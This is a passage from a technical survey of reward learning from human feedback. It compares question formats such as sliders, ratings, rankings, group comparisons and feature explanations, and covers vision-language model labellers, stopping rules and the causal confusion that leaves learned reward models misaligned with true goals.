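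Each round starts by training an agent on the current reward. The software then pairs the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task, which need not be good. A rival method without a reference policy compared the tomato agent's trajectories only with each other, so every trajectory in the comparisons led to the sprinkler. The reward model learned from the answers to value the three tomatoes along the way, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

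Suppose the written reward gives a trip to the sprinkler 10 points and the reference policy's partial watering 4 points, and the labeller prefers the watering. The correction could raise the 4 or lower the 10. Raising the 4 would teach the agent to imitate a mediocre policy, so the loss discourages it:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big]}_{\text{ranked correctly}} + \lambda\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]}_{\text{ranked wrongly}}$$

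L_pref is the usual loss on the answers, g(τ) is the total correction over a trajectory, and the bars are averages over pairs. The middle term discourages changes to the reward on pairs that the written version already ranks correctly. In the other pairs, the last term discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory, so most of the correction applies to the behaviour the labeller rejected. The factor λ shrinks as answers accumulate, so these assumptions have less influence when there is more data.

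A scripted labeller whose errors followed the Bradley–Terry model answered 361 comparisons per round in the grid world and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. After two rounds, the repaired reward beat every alternative on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on traffic. In the grid world, an agent that learned from scratch was still failing after 1,800 labels. Its reward model gave reward for every visit to a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first, so the agent stayed on a single tomato.

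These are fewer labels than the alternatives needed, but still too many to ask of experts. If each pair took 44 seconds, as it did for the people who judged the kitchen robot, a single pandemic round would take 76 hours. Much of that work would be redundant, because the 6,241 comparisons pair each of 79 trajectories from the agent with each of 79 from the reference policy. If the answers were consistent, about 930 well-chosen comparisons could rank all 158 trajectories, and the ranking would give the answer for every pair.

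How much the written reward helps depends on where it is wrong. The researchers construct a problem with n options in which the written reward overrates one bad option but ranks the best option next. A single comparison with the reference policy exposes the bad option, while random pairs would take n/2 comparisons on average. In another constructed problem, the agent's second choice is better than the reference policy but still isn't the best. The labeller's answer then agrees with the written reward, so the correction doesn't change and the agent never finds the best option.

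The method reduces human labelling, but someone has to write the original reward and supply a reference policy, and retraining an agent after every round takes compute. The reference policy does not have to be good, since the method still matched or beat the alternatives with a random one.

### Letting a vision-language model answer

An AI model can also replace the person altogether. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, shows a vision-language model two images of the robot and a sentence describing the task. The model first writes an analysis of the images, then turns it into a label when prompted a second time. RL-VLM-F then fits a reward model to these labels in the usual way. Having the model compare images worked better than asking it for a numerical score, much as people compare more reliably than they score.

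*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, tests whether such a model should rank several images at once. Long rankings tire people but not AI models, and one ranking of five images implies ten pairwise answers, which RL-VLM-F would need 20 requests to collect. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images at a time, drawn at random from a simulated robot arm's stored experience.

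They fitted the reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best image, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three images with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the predicted chance of that exact order is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2 + e^1} \times \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$$

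The alternatives were splitting the same rankings into pairs, asking about one pair per request, and RL-VLM-F. The best Plackett–Luce version reached an average final success rate of 86%, and it matched the agent trained on the true reward at opening a drawer. On two of the three tasks, one of the two ranking methods had the highest average success.

This is modest evidence for rankings. A pairwise method did best on the remaining task. The claim that Plackett–Luce was competitive everywhere also relies on picking its best ranking size for each task, which gave it three chances and the pairwise methods one. A team without a known reward function wouldn't know in advance which size to use. So the case for rankings is mostly that they need fewer requests, which saves computing costs but no human time.

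Good results on these tasks also don't show that the labels would work for other goals. Both RL-VLM-F and the ranking test use still images, which can show whether a drawer is open but not whether the arm opened it gently or with a jerk. A person watching clips would see the difference at once, but Meta-World counts both as successes.

Wang and colleagues found that RL-VLM-F's labels were much less accurate than PrefO2O's. They attribute this to the model judging how plausible a scene looks instead of how the robot behaves. The comparison is weaker because they used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and because they report that RL-VLM-F's accuracy collapsed when the source tasks came from a different robot. That drop is hard to explain, since RL-VLM-F doesn't use source tasks.

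Their measure of accuracy was agreement with a script that knew the true reward, so it doesn't show how often a vision-language model agrees with people. A team can check this for its own task by having people label some of the same pairs. If the model and the people agree on 85% of 200 pairs, the true rate is probably within 5 percentage points of that. Labelling 200 pairs takes about 13 minutes at 4 seconds each. The right benchmark is how often people agree with themselves, which was 79% to 89% for videos of a robot arm.

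The labels from a vision-language model reflect how it interprets the wishes of whoever wrote the task description. That interpretation depends on the model's training data and on the choices of the company that trained it. For some projects this changes little, because human labellers also follow someone else's instructions. The contractors who labelled robot clips in 2017 did so, and a model that follows the same instructions equally well is a fair substitute.

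A vision-language model is a poor substitute for human labellers when the project is meant to find out what particular people want. Lyu and colleagues found that some labellers put safety first and others efficiency. If the task description mentions neither, the model's labels would depend on its defaults, and thousands of them could agree with each other without reflecting either group. The model's labels also can't show how close a particular person with paralysis wants a kitchen robot to come. Someone has to ask that person, and can then add the answer to the task description.

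## Letting people say more than which clip is better

Even with better-chosen pairs and labels borrowed from other tasks, each comparison still gives at most one bit, because the question has only two possible answers. A question with more possible answers can give more. Someone who has just watched two clips usually knows whether one was far better or only slightly better, and often knows why. Saying so takes a few more seconds and creates new ways to make mistakes, so a richer answer is worthwhile only if the extra information outweighs the added time and mistakes.

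The most that an answer can convey is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers.

| What the person does | Possible answers | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two clips | 2 | 1 bit |
| Picks one of them or "about equal" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Moves a slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Rates one clip good or bad | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rates one clip from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
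| Ranks five clips | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| Sorts ten clips into a better and a worse group | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Picks the better clip and which of seven features decided it | 14 | 3.8 bits |
| Picks the better clip and ticks any of five reasons | 64 | 6 bits |

A person would reach these figures only by never making a mistake and using every answer equally often. Real answers fall well short, by widely varying amounts.

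### Showing how strong a preference is

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider. The person drags it towards the better clip, further for a stronger preference, or leaves it in the middle. It runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For a person who makes no errors, the position is

$$\psi = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{\beta}$$

where β is the difference in reward at which this person pushes the slider all the way. Larger differences also put it at the end. If β is 8, a clip that leads by 2 puts the slider at 0.25 and one that leads by 4 puts it at 0.5. Some people move a slider boldly and others timidly, so the software estimates β together with the weights of the reward function, which is a weighted sum of known features.

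A plain choice shows only which of two totals is larger, while a slider position between the ends gives an equation for the difference between them. Even if β is unknown, positions of 0.25 and 0.5 mean that the second difference is twice the first. In principle, slider positions can therefore show whether a possible win outweighs a possible loss, which no number of error-free choices between single outcomes can do.

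People don't place a slider exactly, so the model adds a random error to the position. The error's standard deviation was 0.1 in the main simulations, but pilot tests with real users suggested 0.35, more than a sixth of the slider's length. If the true positions are spread evenly, a slider answer gives about 2.3 bits with the smaller error and only about 0.9 with the larger one. In the same model with the larger error, a three-button choice that includes "about equal" gives about 0.7 bits. The slider then gives a third more information per answer than the three buttons, although the table suggests nearly three times as much. It would lose that advantage if each slider answer took a third longer than pressing a button.

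The simulations used a driving task with ten features and 20 answers per simulated person. Wilde and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. When information gain selected the pairs, the slider scored 0.86 and the three-way choice scored 0.77. With random pairs, the scores were 0.75 and 0.64. The driving behaviour had little room to improve, since the three-way choice with information gain already earned 97% of the best possible reward.

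The researchers then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, who each taught a robot to serve a drink. After ten answers per method, the reward functions learned from sliders predicted people's answers to ten new questions better than those learned from the three-way choice (p < 0.001 in both studies). The new questions also used a slider, so the test favoured a model that had already learned how each person moves one. People's ratings of the behaviour each method had learned didn't differ significantly, so these studies don't show that the slider produces a robot people like better. People also found the three-way choice slightly easier (p < 0.01) and didn't rate the slider as more expressive.

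### Rating one clip at a time

A rating needs only one clip. It also records something that a comparison can't, which is that both clips in a pair were bad. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let people put each clip in one of n classes, such as "bad" and "good". The method adds up the reward model's numbers for the clip and rescales the total so that the lowest among the rated clips is 0 and the highest is 1. If this rescaled total is R, the predicted chance that the person picks class i is proportional to

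$$e^{-k (R - b_i)(R - b_{i+1})}$$

where b_i and b_{i+1} are the lower and upper boundaries of the class and k reflects how consistent the person is. The exponent is positive inside the class and negative outside it. With two classes, a boundary at 0.5 and k = 30, a clip with R = 0.6 has a 95% chance of a "good" rating. The reward model then trains on the ratings with the usual cross-entropy loss.

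The software sets the boundaries between ratings according to how often each person uses each rating. If someone calls 60 of 100 clips bad, it sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted total reward and puts the boundary between the 60th and the 61st. A strict rater and a generous one can then teach the same reward function, which partly answers the usual objection to scores.

White and colleagues gave 20 people 30 minutes with each method, in random order. Seven taught the simulated robot Cheetah to run, seven taught a swimming robot and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. People gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, or 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per comparison. Ratings were faster because each one required watching one clip instead of two. Per clip, comparing was faster, since 8.7 comparisons a minute cover 17.4 clips.

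Given equal time, ratings trained the running and swimming robots about as well as comparisons or better. People also found rating less demanding and less discouraging, and felt they had done it more successfully, but they were evenly split on which method they liked more.

Results vary a lot between people. One person's ratings for Cheetah produced a final reward below −10, while all the other Cheetah runs ended above zero and usually above 20. Ratings clearly beat comparisons among the best three people in each task, but a team can't know in advance who its best labellers will be. Ratings also beat comparisons on both robots in single runs where one of the researchers did the labelling.

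The study used only two classes, so each rating gave at most one bit. With more classes, each rating can carry more information, but the choice is harder. When one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips with two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. With scripted ratings, five or six classes beat comparisons on the two-legged Walker. On the four-legged Quadruped, two or three classes did best, and adding more made the results worse. The script spaced its class boundaries evenly, and the researchers suspect this spacing didn't suit Quadruped.

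Ratings also become less useful as the agent improves. Once 95% of its clips deserve a "good", the next rating gives at most 0.29 bits and doesn't help the reward model tell a good clip from an excellent one. A comparison between two good clips can still give nearly one bit. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons, but they didn't test this combination.

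### Ranking several clips

A person who ranks k clips settles k(k − 1)/2 pairs at once, but many of those pairs follow from others, so the ranking conveys less than one bit per pair. For example, if clip A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. There are k! possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most log₂(k!) bits.

| Clips ranked | Pairs implied | Most it can convey | Comparisons that always suffice to sort them |
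|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 bits | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 bits | 7 |
| 8 | 28 | 15.3 bits | 16 |

A ranking of five clips therefore replaces about seven well-chosen comparisons rather than ten. It can still save time, because the person watches five clips instead of the 14 shown in seven comparisons. When Chen and colleagues timed people with still images, a full ranking took about four times as long as a comparison. At that ratio, ranking five options would save time, but ranking three would not.

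Splitting a ranking into pairs can also turn one mistake into several. If a person ranks the best of five clips last, four of the ten pairs are wrong, and a reward model that treats the pairs as separate answers counts them as four independent mistakes. The Plackett–Luce formula, which researchers have used for rankings produced by an AI model, instead treats a ranking of five clips as four successive choices of the best remaining clip.

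### Comparing whole groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface in which people compare groups of clips. One half of the screen is a round chart of all the agent's recent clips. The software arranges them in a tree, with similar movements on the same branch, so clicking a branch selects a whole group. The other half plays the videos of two selected groups side by side. The person can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, and then mark the better group. Grey lines suggest comparisons between groups on which the reward models disagree, and coloured lines show the comparisons already made.

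One judgement produces several labels for the reward model. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, the software draws eight pairs, each with one clip from each group, so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers used all 40 possible pairs instead, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

How much information such a judgement conveys depends on who made the groups. If the software made them and the person only picked the better one, the answer conveys at most one bit, even though it adds eight labels. If the person sorted all 13 clips into the two groups, each clip could have gone in either, so the sorting conveys up to 13 bits for the same number of labels.

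Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work tried both this group interface and ordinary comparisons. They taught Hopper to move to the right, with its height as a tiebreaker. Each person spent 21 minutes with each tool, in seven three-minute rounds, and the software retrained the agent between rounds. The researchers asked them to follow the software's suggestions about two thirds of the time when using the group interface.

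| Result | Ordinary comparisons | Group interface |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in 21 minutes | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Labels that contradict the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
| People whose agent did better | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The group interface also produced the four best agents. But the difference in average reward isn't statistically significant, and if the two tools were equally good, the group interface would still win at least seven of ten 17% of the time. The drop in errors raises the most information a label can give from 0.45 to 0.51 bits, so most of the apparent gain comes from the number of labels, which aren't independent answers.

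All but one participant called the group interface efficient, and nine felt it gave them more control. However, participants rated ordinary comparisons as easier to use. The person who trained the best agent found the group interface "more cognitively demanding", and another needed several rounds to get used to it. Hired labellers might gain less from it, because these participants were specialists who had half an hour of training in the tools before each session.

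A larger figure, 69% higher final reward than with ordinary comparisons, comes from simulated people on six tasks and depends on information real people don't have. To imitate someone exploring the chart, the simulation chose groups by their true rewards, spreading its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. A real person sees only the videos and a chart that doesn't show which branches are good.

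The simulation helps explain where the benefit comes from. When Kompatscher and colleagues limited every method to the same number of labels, groups the software picked did worse than ordinary comparisons (p = 0.035). Groups picked by exploring did better than the software's, but their lead over ordinary comparisons was not significant (p = 0.078). Grouping alone adds labels of lower value, and the person's freedom to find useful contrasts has to compensate for that lower value.

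The researchers illustrate such a contrast with a robot learning to walk. Early clips mostly show it falling, and the obvious comparisons all favour standing over lying down. A reward model trained only on these comparisons teaches the robot to stand still. A person who can browse the clips may find one of the robot crawling forward and mark it as better than lying still. Browsing works best with fewer than 200 clips per round, because the chart becomes crowded beyond that.

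### Naming the feature that decided the choice

Researchers can also ask people why they chose a clip. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people compared two ways of driving a simulated car and then picked which of seven features most influenced their choice. The features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

The model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. That contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by how much the two clips differ on it. Suppose the contributions are 2.4 for distance to other cars, 1.0 for speed and 0.3 for lane position, and the other features don't differ. If there were only these three options, the chance that a person names distance would be

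$$\frac{e^{2.4}}{e^{2.4} + e^{1.0} + e^{0.3}} = 0.73$$

The answer suggests that distance probably has a large weight. A plain choice would not show which of the three differences mattered. The software multiplies the probability of that answer by the usual Bradley–Terry probability for the choice itself and updates its estimate of all the weights.

Ten people answered 20 questions with the feature follow-up and 20 without. They then watched the driving learned from each set of answers in ten new situations, and preferred the driving learned with features 74% of the time. They rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 and said answering them made the clips easier to compare.

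This evidence is unusually direct because real people judged the final behaviour. But the test favoured the follow-up, which took extra time, because Basu and colleagues matched the number of questions rather than the minutes spent. If the follow-up doubled the time per question, a fair test would have set it against 40 plain comparisons.

The plain comparisons may also have been a weak baseline, because the software chose them by volume removal, which tends to pick clips people can hardly tell apart. With feature questions added, the same rule picked pairs that differed in only a few respects. In a pilot test, people's choices fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with a consistency factor of 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for those with a feature question. For two clips whose rewards differ by 0.5, that means picking the better one 69% of the time with plain comparisons and 94% with a feature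 question. Choosing better pairs could produce some of this improvement without the feature question.

People should also be able to answer "I don't know" to the follow-up. In a simulation with one set of true weights, this option raised the probability that the software gave to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. But the probability fell to 0.23 when the rule for choosing questions also tried to anticipate these answers. The researchers suspect that volume removal interacts badly with the option, so a team should offer it but not try to anticipate its use when choosing questions.

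### What people leave unsaid

People who give a reason also reveal what they didn't think worth mentioning. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use these omissions to create more labels. Suppose a person prefers a tall, heavy green mushroom to a short, light red one and explains the choice by colour alone. They assume that height and weight played no part in this choice and swap them between the two mushrooms. That gives three new pairs, such as a short, light green one against a tall, heavy red one, and the green mushroom is labelled as preferred in each. If four unmentioned features differ, one answer gives 15 new pairs.

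The method also asks which mushroom is better on each feature separately. The reward model has one part per feature, and the loss combines the answers about features with the answers about whole mushrooms:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\beta)\, L_{\text{whole}} + \beta\, L_{\text{features}}$$

Both terms have the same cross-entropy form as the loss for clips. The experiments used β = 0.5. With six features, the separate preferences can provide as many as six more bits, and a list of the features that mattered can provide as many as six beyond that.

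In one study, 36 people each answered 30 questions. Twelve gave only plain choices, 12 also judged every feature, and 12 judged every feature and described what mattered. The reward models trained on the most detailed answers were the most accurate, especially when only one of the six features mattered. This makes sense because a plain choice between two mushrooms that differ in every feature gives little information about which feature matters.

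The results on effort are harder to believe. People who judged every feature took longer (p = 0.03) and were more frustrated (p = 0.01) than those who gave plain choices. Those who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration over plain choices. Extra work can't by itself make a task shorter, so chance differences between groups of 12 probably explain part of this pattern. Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions don't significantly increase effort, but the groups were too small to rule out an increase that would matter over a thousand answers.

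The participants also weren't expressing their own tastes. The researchers gave them a scoring rule and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so they knew exactly which features counted. People judging by their own preferences may forget to mention a feature that matters to them. If the green mushroom also smelled better and the person didn't say so, the software would wrongly predict that they'd prefer a stinking green mushroom to a pleasant-smelling red one. The method is also harder to apply to clips, because nobody can swap the speeds of two robots and leave their postures unchanged.

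### Free language

A sentence can carry almost any amount of information, so the practical limit is how much of it the software can use. Peng and colleagues tested their method on descriptions people had written about flights, each with eight features such as price and number of stops. One description was "more stops good, but long length of stops bad". GPT-4 turned each description into eight yes-or-no entries that recorded whether each feature mattered. This discarded the words "good" and "bad", so the method had to learn from the comparisons whether people preferred more or less of each feature.

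Even with this loss, the method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, across 20 reward functions. Real people wrote the descriptions, but a program made the choices between flights. The test therefore shows that software can use messy language, but not how well people's own choices would match their words.

Feedback in language may also be easier for people to give. The adults with paralysis who judged a kitchen robot found it less burdensome to comment freely than to compare every pair.

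### Ticking a reason from a list

A list of reasons is easier to process than free text. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons in which people picked the better of two routes for a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness".

The reward model learns from the reasons indirectly. Its network has a shared layer that feeds two outputs, one for the reward and one that predicts which reasons the person ticked. Training on both pushes the shared layer to represent features such as clearance and smoothness, which the reward output can then use. The agent then trains on a handwritten task reward plus the learned human reward weighted by 0.1 or 0.2.

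The researchers also tested a form of regularisation that needs no extra input from people. It penalises the reward model for very large rewards and for sudden jumps in reward from one step to the next.

| What the reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
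| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

The last two columns show how often three annotators preferred the vehicle's behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. Collecting reasons as well as choices helped a great deal compared with collecting choices alone. But regularisation helped at least as much on every measure in the table, and it took no human time. When regularisation was already in use, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other and left the annotators' preferences almost unchanged.

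Before asking people for more information, a team should therefore check whether its reward model makes good use of the answers it already has. When the reward was learned from choices alone, the vehicle succeeded no more often than with the handwritten reward, which had a 67.5% success rate. The plain method made poor use of its 350 answers, and asking people for their reasons was one of two ways to fix that.

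### How long the person took

People answer obvious questions quickly and hesitate over close ones. A computer can record this hesitation without asking anything extra.

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers noisy impressions that drift towards the better option, at a speed v that grows with the difference in reward, and answers when the total reaches a threshold a on either side. In its simplest form, with the noise scaled to 1, the model gives

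$$P(\text{better clip}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\,\frac{e^{2av}-1}{e^{2av}+1}$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry again, with 2av as the difference between the totals. The second adds the decision time, relative to the time for a pair of equally good clips.

| Difference in total reward | Chance of picking the better clip | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
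| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the lead grows from 4 to 8, people's choices barely change but their decision time halves, so response times help most on easy pairs. If choosing the first clip counts as 1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a, which is proportional to the difference in reward, however large that difference is.

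With video, the recorded time also includes watching the clips, moving a hand to the key and getting distracted. If two clips differ only at the end, people answer late even when their preference is strong. People also get faster with practice, as they did in the study of robot-arm videos by Lyu and colleagues, and the software could wrongly treat their faster answers as stronger preferences. A team can record response times at no extra cost, but should correct them for clip length and for changes in each person's speed before training on them.

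### The same number of answers or the same number of minutes

The broadest comparison of formats is *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), which tested six of them on ten simulated tasks:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a poor clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole kind of situation and action
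- comparisons between two such descriptions

A program supplied 10,000 answers of each kind. Agents trained on descriptions or on comparisons between descriptions generally performed best, though demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. On every task, at least one other format did as well as ordinary comparisons or better.

This ranking doesn't carry over to people. To make a description, the program grouped similar steps and reported the average true reward of each group, so the reward model learned directly what each kind of step was worth and didn't have to work out which moments in a clip mattered. To do the same, a person would have to put a number on a particular combination of joint angles and motor commands. The demonstrations and corrections came from agents that had already mastered the task, and a project with no reward function doesn't have such agents.

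The time it takes to collect 10,000 answers also depends on the kind of answer. At the speeds that White and colleagues measured, people could give 10,000 ratings in 12 hours, or make about 6,200 comparisons. Those ratings were just "good" or "bad", and choosing among ten scores would probably be slower. If a demonstration took one minute, a person could give 720 in 12 hours, and 10,000 would take 167 hours.

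Metz and colleagues also trained reward models on smaller random samples of the answers, which is closer to the situation of a team with little human time for labeling. Performance then fell relatively little with comparisons, and noticeably more with ratings and descriptions. The test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the program had used the full dataset to set its rating scale and group the steps. Still, it's a reason not to give up comparisons because of results with 10,000 answers.

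Combining formats has not helped reliably so far. An average of all six reward models matched the best single format on Cheetah but did no better than a typical one on Walker. In earlier trials on Cheetah, combinations of two or three formats often beat the individual formats in them, but only if they left out corrections, the weakest format on that task.

Only the studies of ratings and of the group interface gave real people equal time with each method. In both, the alternative did at least as well as ordinary comparisons, but neither study found a large, reliable improvement in the trained agent. The larger improvements come from studies that used simulated people or gave each method the same number of questions.

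A team can find out in a day whether a richer format helps for its own task. It would pick a practice task with a known reward function, have a few labellers spend equal time on plain comparisons and on one richer format, and alternate which comes first. It would then train a reward model on each set of answers and test both on the same fresh pairs, using the known reward as the answer key. If the richer format doesn't win, the reward model isn't gaining from the extra information, and plain comparisons with an "about equal" button are the better choice.

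Which format to try depends on the task. Good-or-bad ratings suit the early stage, when most clips are clearly one or the other, and comparisons should replace them once nearly all the ratings are the same. A follow-up question about features makes sense if the team can list a few features that labellers understand and the software can measure. The group interface suits a few trained experts who can browse up to 200 clips at a time. A slider is worth testing when the agent will have to weigh a gain against a risk, because the size of a preference can then change which action is best.

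## Deciding when to stop, and what more labels will not fix

A team has to decide when it has enough answers, whatever kind people give. Without a known reward function to compare against, it can't directly measure how good the learned one is. Three checks give a partial indication, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

### Three checks before collecting more labels

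Held-out agreement is the share of human answers kept out of training that the reward model predicts correctly. It takes seconds to compute, but it is imprecise. If the reward model predicts 80 of 100 held-out answers correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%. A rise from 80% to 83% after another day of labelling could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 held-out comparisons, more than many projects use for training.

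Testing the old and new reward models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose they differ on 15 of the 100, and the new model is right on 9 of those and the old one on 6. That is no more surprising than 9 heads in 15 coin tosses. With the same proportions, it would take about 660 test pairs for the 3-point gain to be distinguishable from chance.

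The held-out clips should come from trajectories that the reward model never trained on, and the software should pair them at random, since pairs chosen for being informative are harder to predict. Labellers' mistakes also limit how often the model can agree with them. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, repeated robot-arm videos implied an error rate of about 12% with the ordinary screen. Even a perfect reward model would agree with those labellers only 88% of the time, so 80% agreement may be better than it looks.

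Next, the team plots policy quality against the number of labels. They fit reward models to a quarter, a half and all of the labels, train an agent on each model, and measure how often the agents succeed. This takes computing time but no new labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* includes such a curve for 1,812 human answers about a delivery van on a grid. The researchers split the answers into equal sets, repeated this with different set sizes, and learned a reward function from each set. Sets of about 180 or more answers always led to near-optimal driving, but with about 90 or fewer, success depended on which model of human choice the researchers used.

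Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with 250 labels, 72% with 500 and 78% with 1,000. The second doubling added half as many percentage points as the first, so the next might add 3. Collecting those 1,000 extra labels would take 1.1 hours at 4 seconds per label, but 12 hours at the 44 seconds that people with paralysis needed for videos of a kitchen robot. If people label throughout training, success rates for random subsets of the labels are only a guide to what fewer labels would have achieved, because a random half includes answers about behaviour the agent hadn't yet learned halfway through.

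Someone should watch the trained agent's whole trajectories from several starting positions. The reward model's score can't replace this, because training raises that score whether or not the behaviour is good.

### A rule for ending the questions

Bıyık and colleagues derived a stopping rule for software that chooses its questions by information gain. Each question has a cost, which can reflect the time an answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The software looks for the question with the highest value of

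$$\text{information gain} - \text{cost}$$

and stops if even that value is negative.

Suppose a comparison takes 4 seconds, the person picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, and the team is willing to spend 20 seconds per bit. A comparison is then worth making only if it is expected to yield at least 0.2 bits. The table shows the best available pair at three stages of learning.

| Chance that the first clip is better, given the answers so far | Information gain | Gain minus cost | Decision |
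|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 bits | 0.33 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.21 bits | 0.01 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.12 bits | −0.08 | Stop |

Stopping when the best next question gives too little information is reasonable because answers generally give less information as the learner knows more, so later questions shouldn't be worth asking either. The proof covers questions fixed in advance, but there are exceptions when each question can depend on the last answer. Suppose six equally likely reward functions form three pairs, and the software can ask only whether the true one is in a particular pair or is one particular function. With error-free answers, the best first question gives 0.92 bits, and the best second question gives a full bit whatever the first answer was. If questions are worth asking only when they give at least 0.95 bits each on average, the rule stops immediately, although the two questions together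 average 0.96 bits. The loss here is tiny, but it shows that the rule isn't exact.

A bigger difficulty is the assumption that a bit is worth 20 seconds. If it were worth 40, the software would keep asking beyond the last row of the table. If it were still worth 20 but each comparison took 44 seconds, a comparison would have to yield at least 2.2 bits to be worth asking. A binary answer gives at most one bit, so the software wouldn't ask anything. Bits also differ in value, since one might settle whether a robot should keep away from people and another might refine a weight that never changes what the robot does.

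Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated people to set the penalty for asking a question. For each person, they found the penalty that would have ended the questions once learning levelled off, and then they averaged these penalties. With 100 new simulated people, the rule stopped close to the best total of information minus penalties on all four tasks. This shows that the rule works for a given penalty, but finding the penalty required knowing the true reward functions, so a team could do the same only on a practice task.

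The stopping rule also depends on which reward functions the software considers possible. If they all share a mistake, they make the same predictions, so the information gain falls to zero and the software stops asking questions without correcting the mistake.

### Which faults need more labels

The next table lists common reasons for a disappointing agent. The symptoms can overlap, so it shows where to look first.

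| Fault | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Held-out agreement and policy quality still rise as labels are added | Collect more labels |
| A misleading cue | Held-out agreement is high, but the agent behaves badly and the reward model rates it highly | Show different clips, change the reward model's inputs or ask for rankings |
| A wrong assumption about how people judge | Agreement levels off well below the ceiling set by labellers' errors | Reword the question or change the model of the person |
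| Misjudged reliability | Predictions made with 95% confidence are wrong much more than 5% of the time | Fit the person's error rate |
| Labellers with different goals | Labellers agree with themselves but not with each other | Give clearer instructions or learn separate reward models |
| An agent that hasn't finished learning | The reward model rates a good example above the agent's behaviour | Improve the agent's training, without new labels |

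### High agreement and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward models that predict preferences well but produce bad behaviour when agents are trained on them. "Causal confusion" means that a model relies on something that accompanies success but doesn't cause it. Their simulated tasks included a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a patient and a robot scratching an itch. To get trajectories of varied quality, they varied how often a well-trained agent acted at random, from never to always. A script then compared every pair of whole trajectories without error.

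| Task | Labels | Held-out agreement | Success | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
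| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every row, the reward model scored the failing agent higher than the agent trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the reward model. With the running robot Cheetah and the largest set of labels, however, the reward model gave the failing agent 191 and the agent trained on the true reward 816. In that case the learned reward was fairly good, but the agent failed to maximise it.

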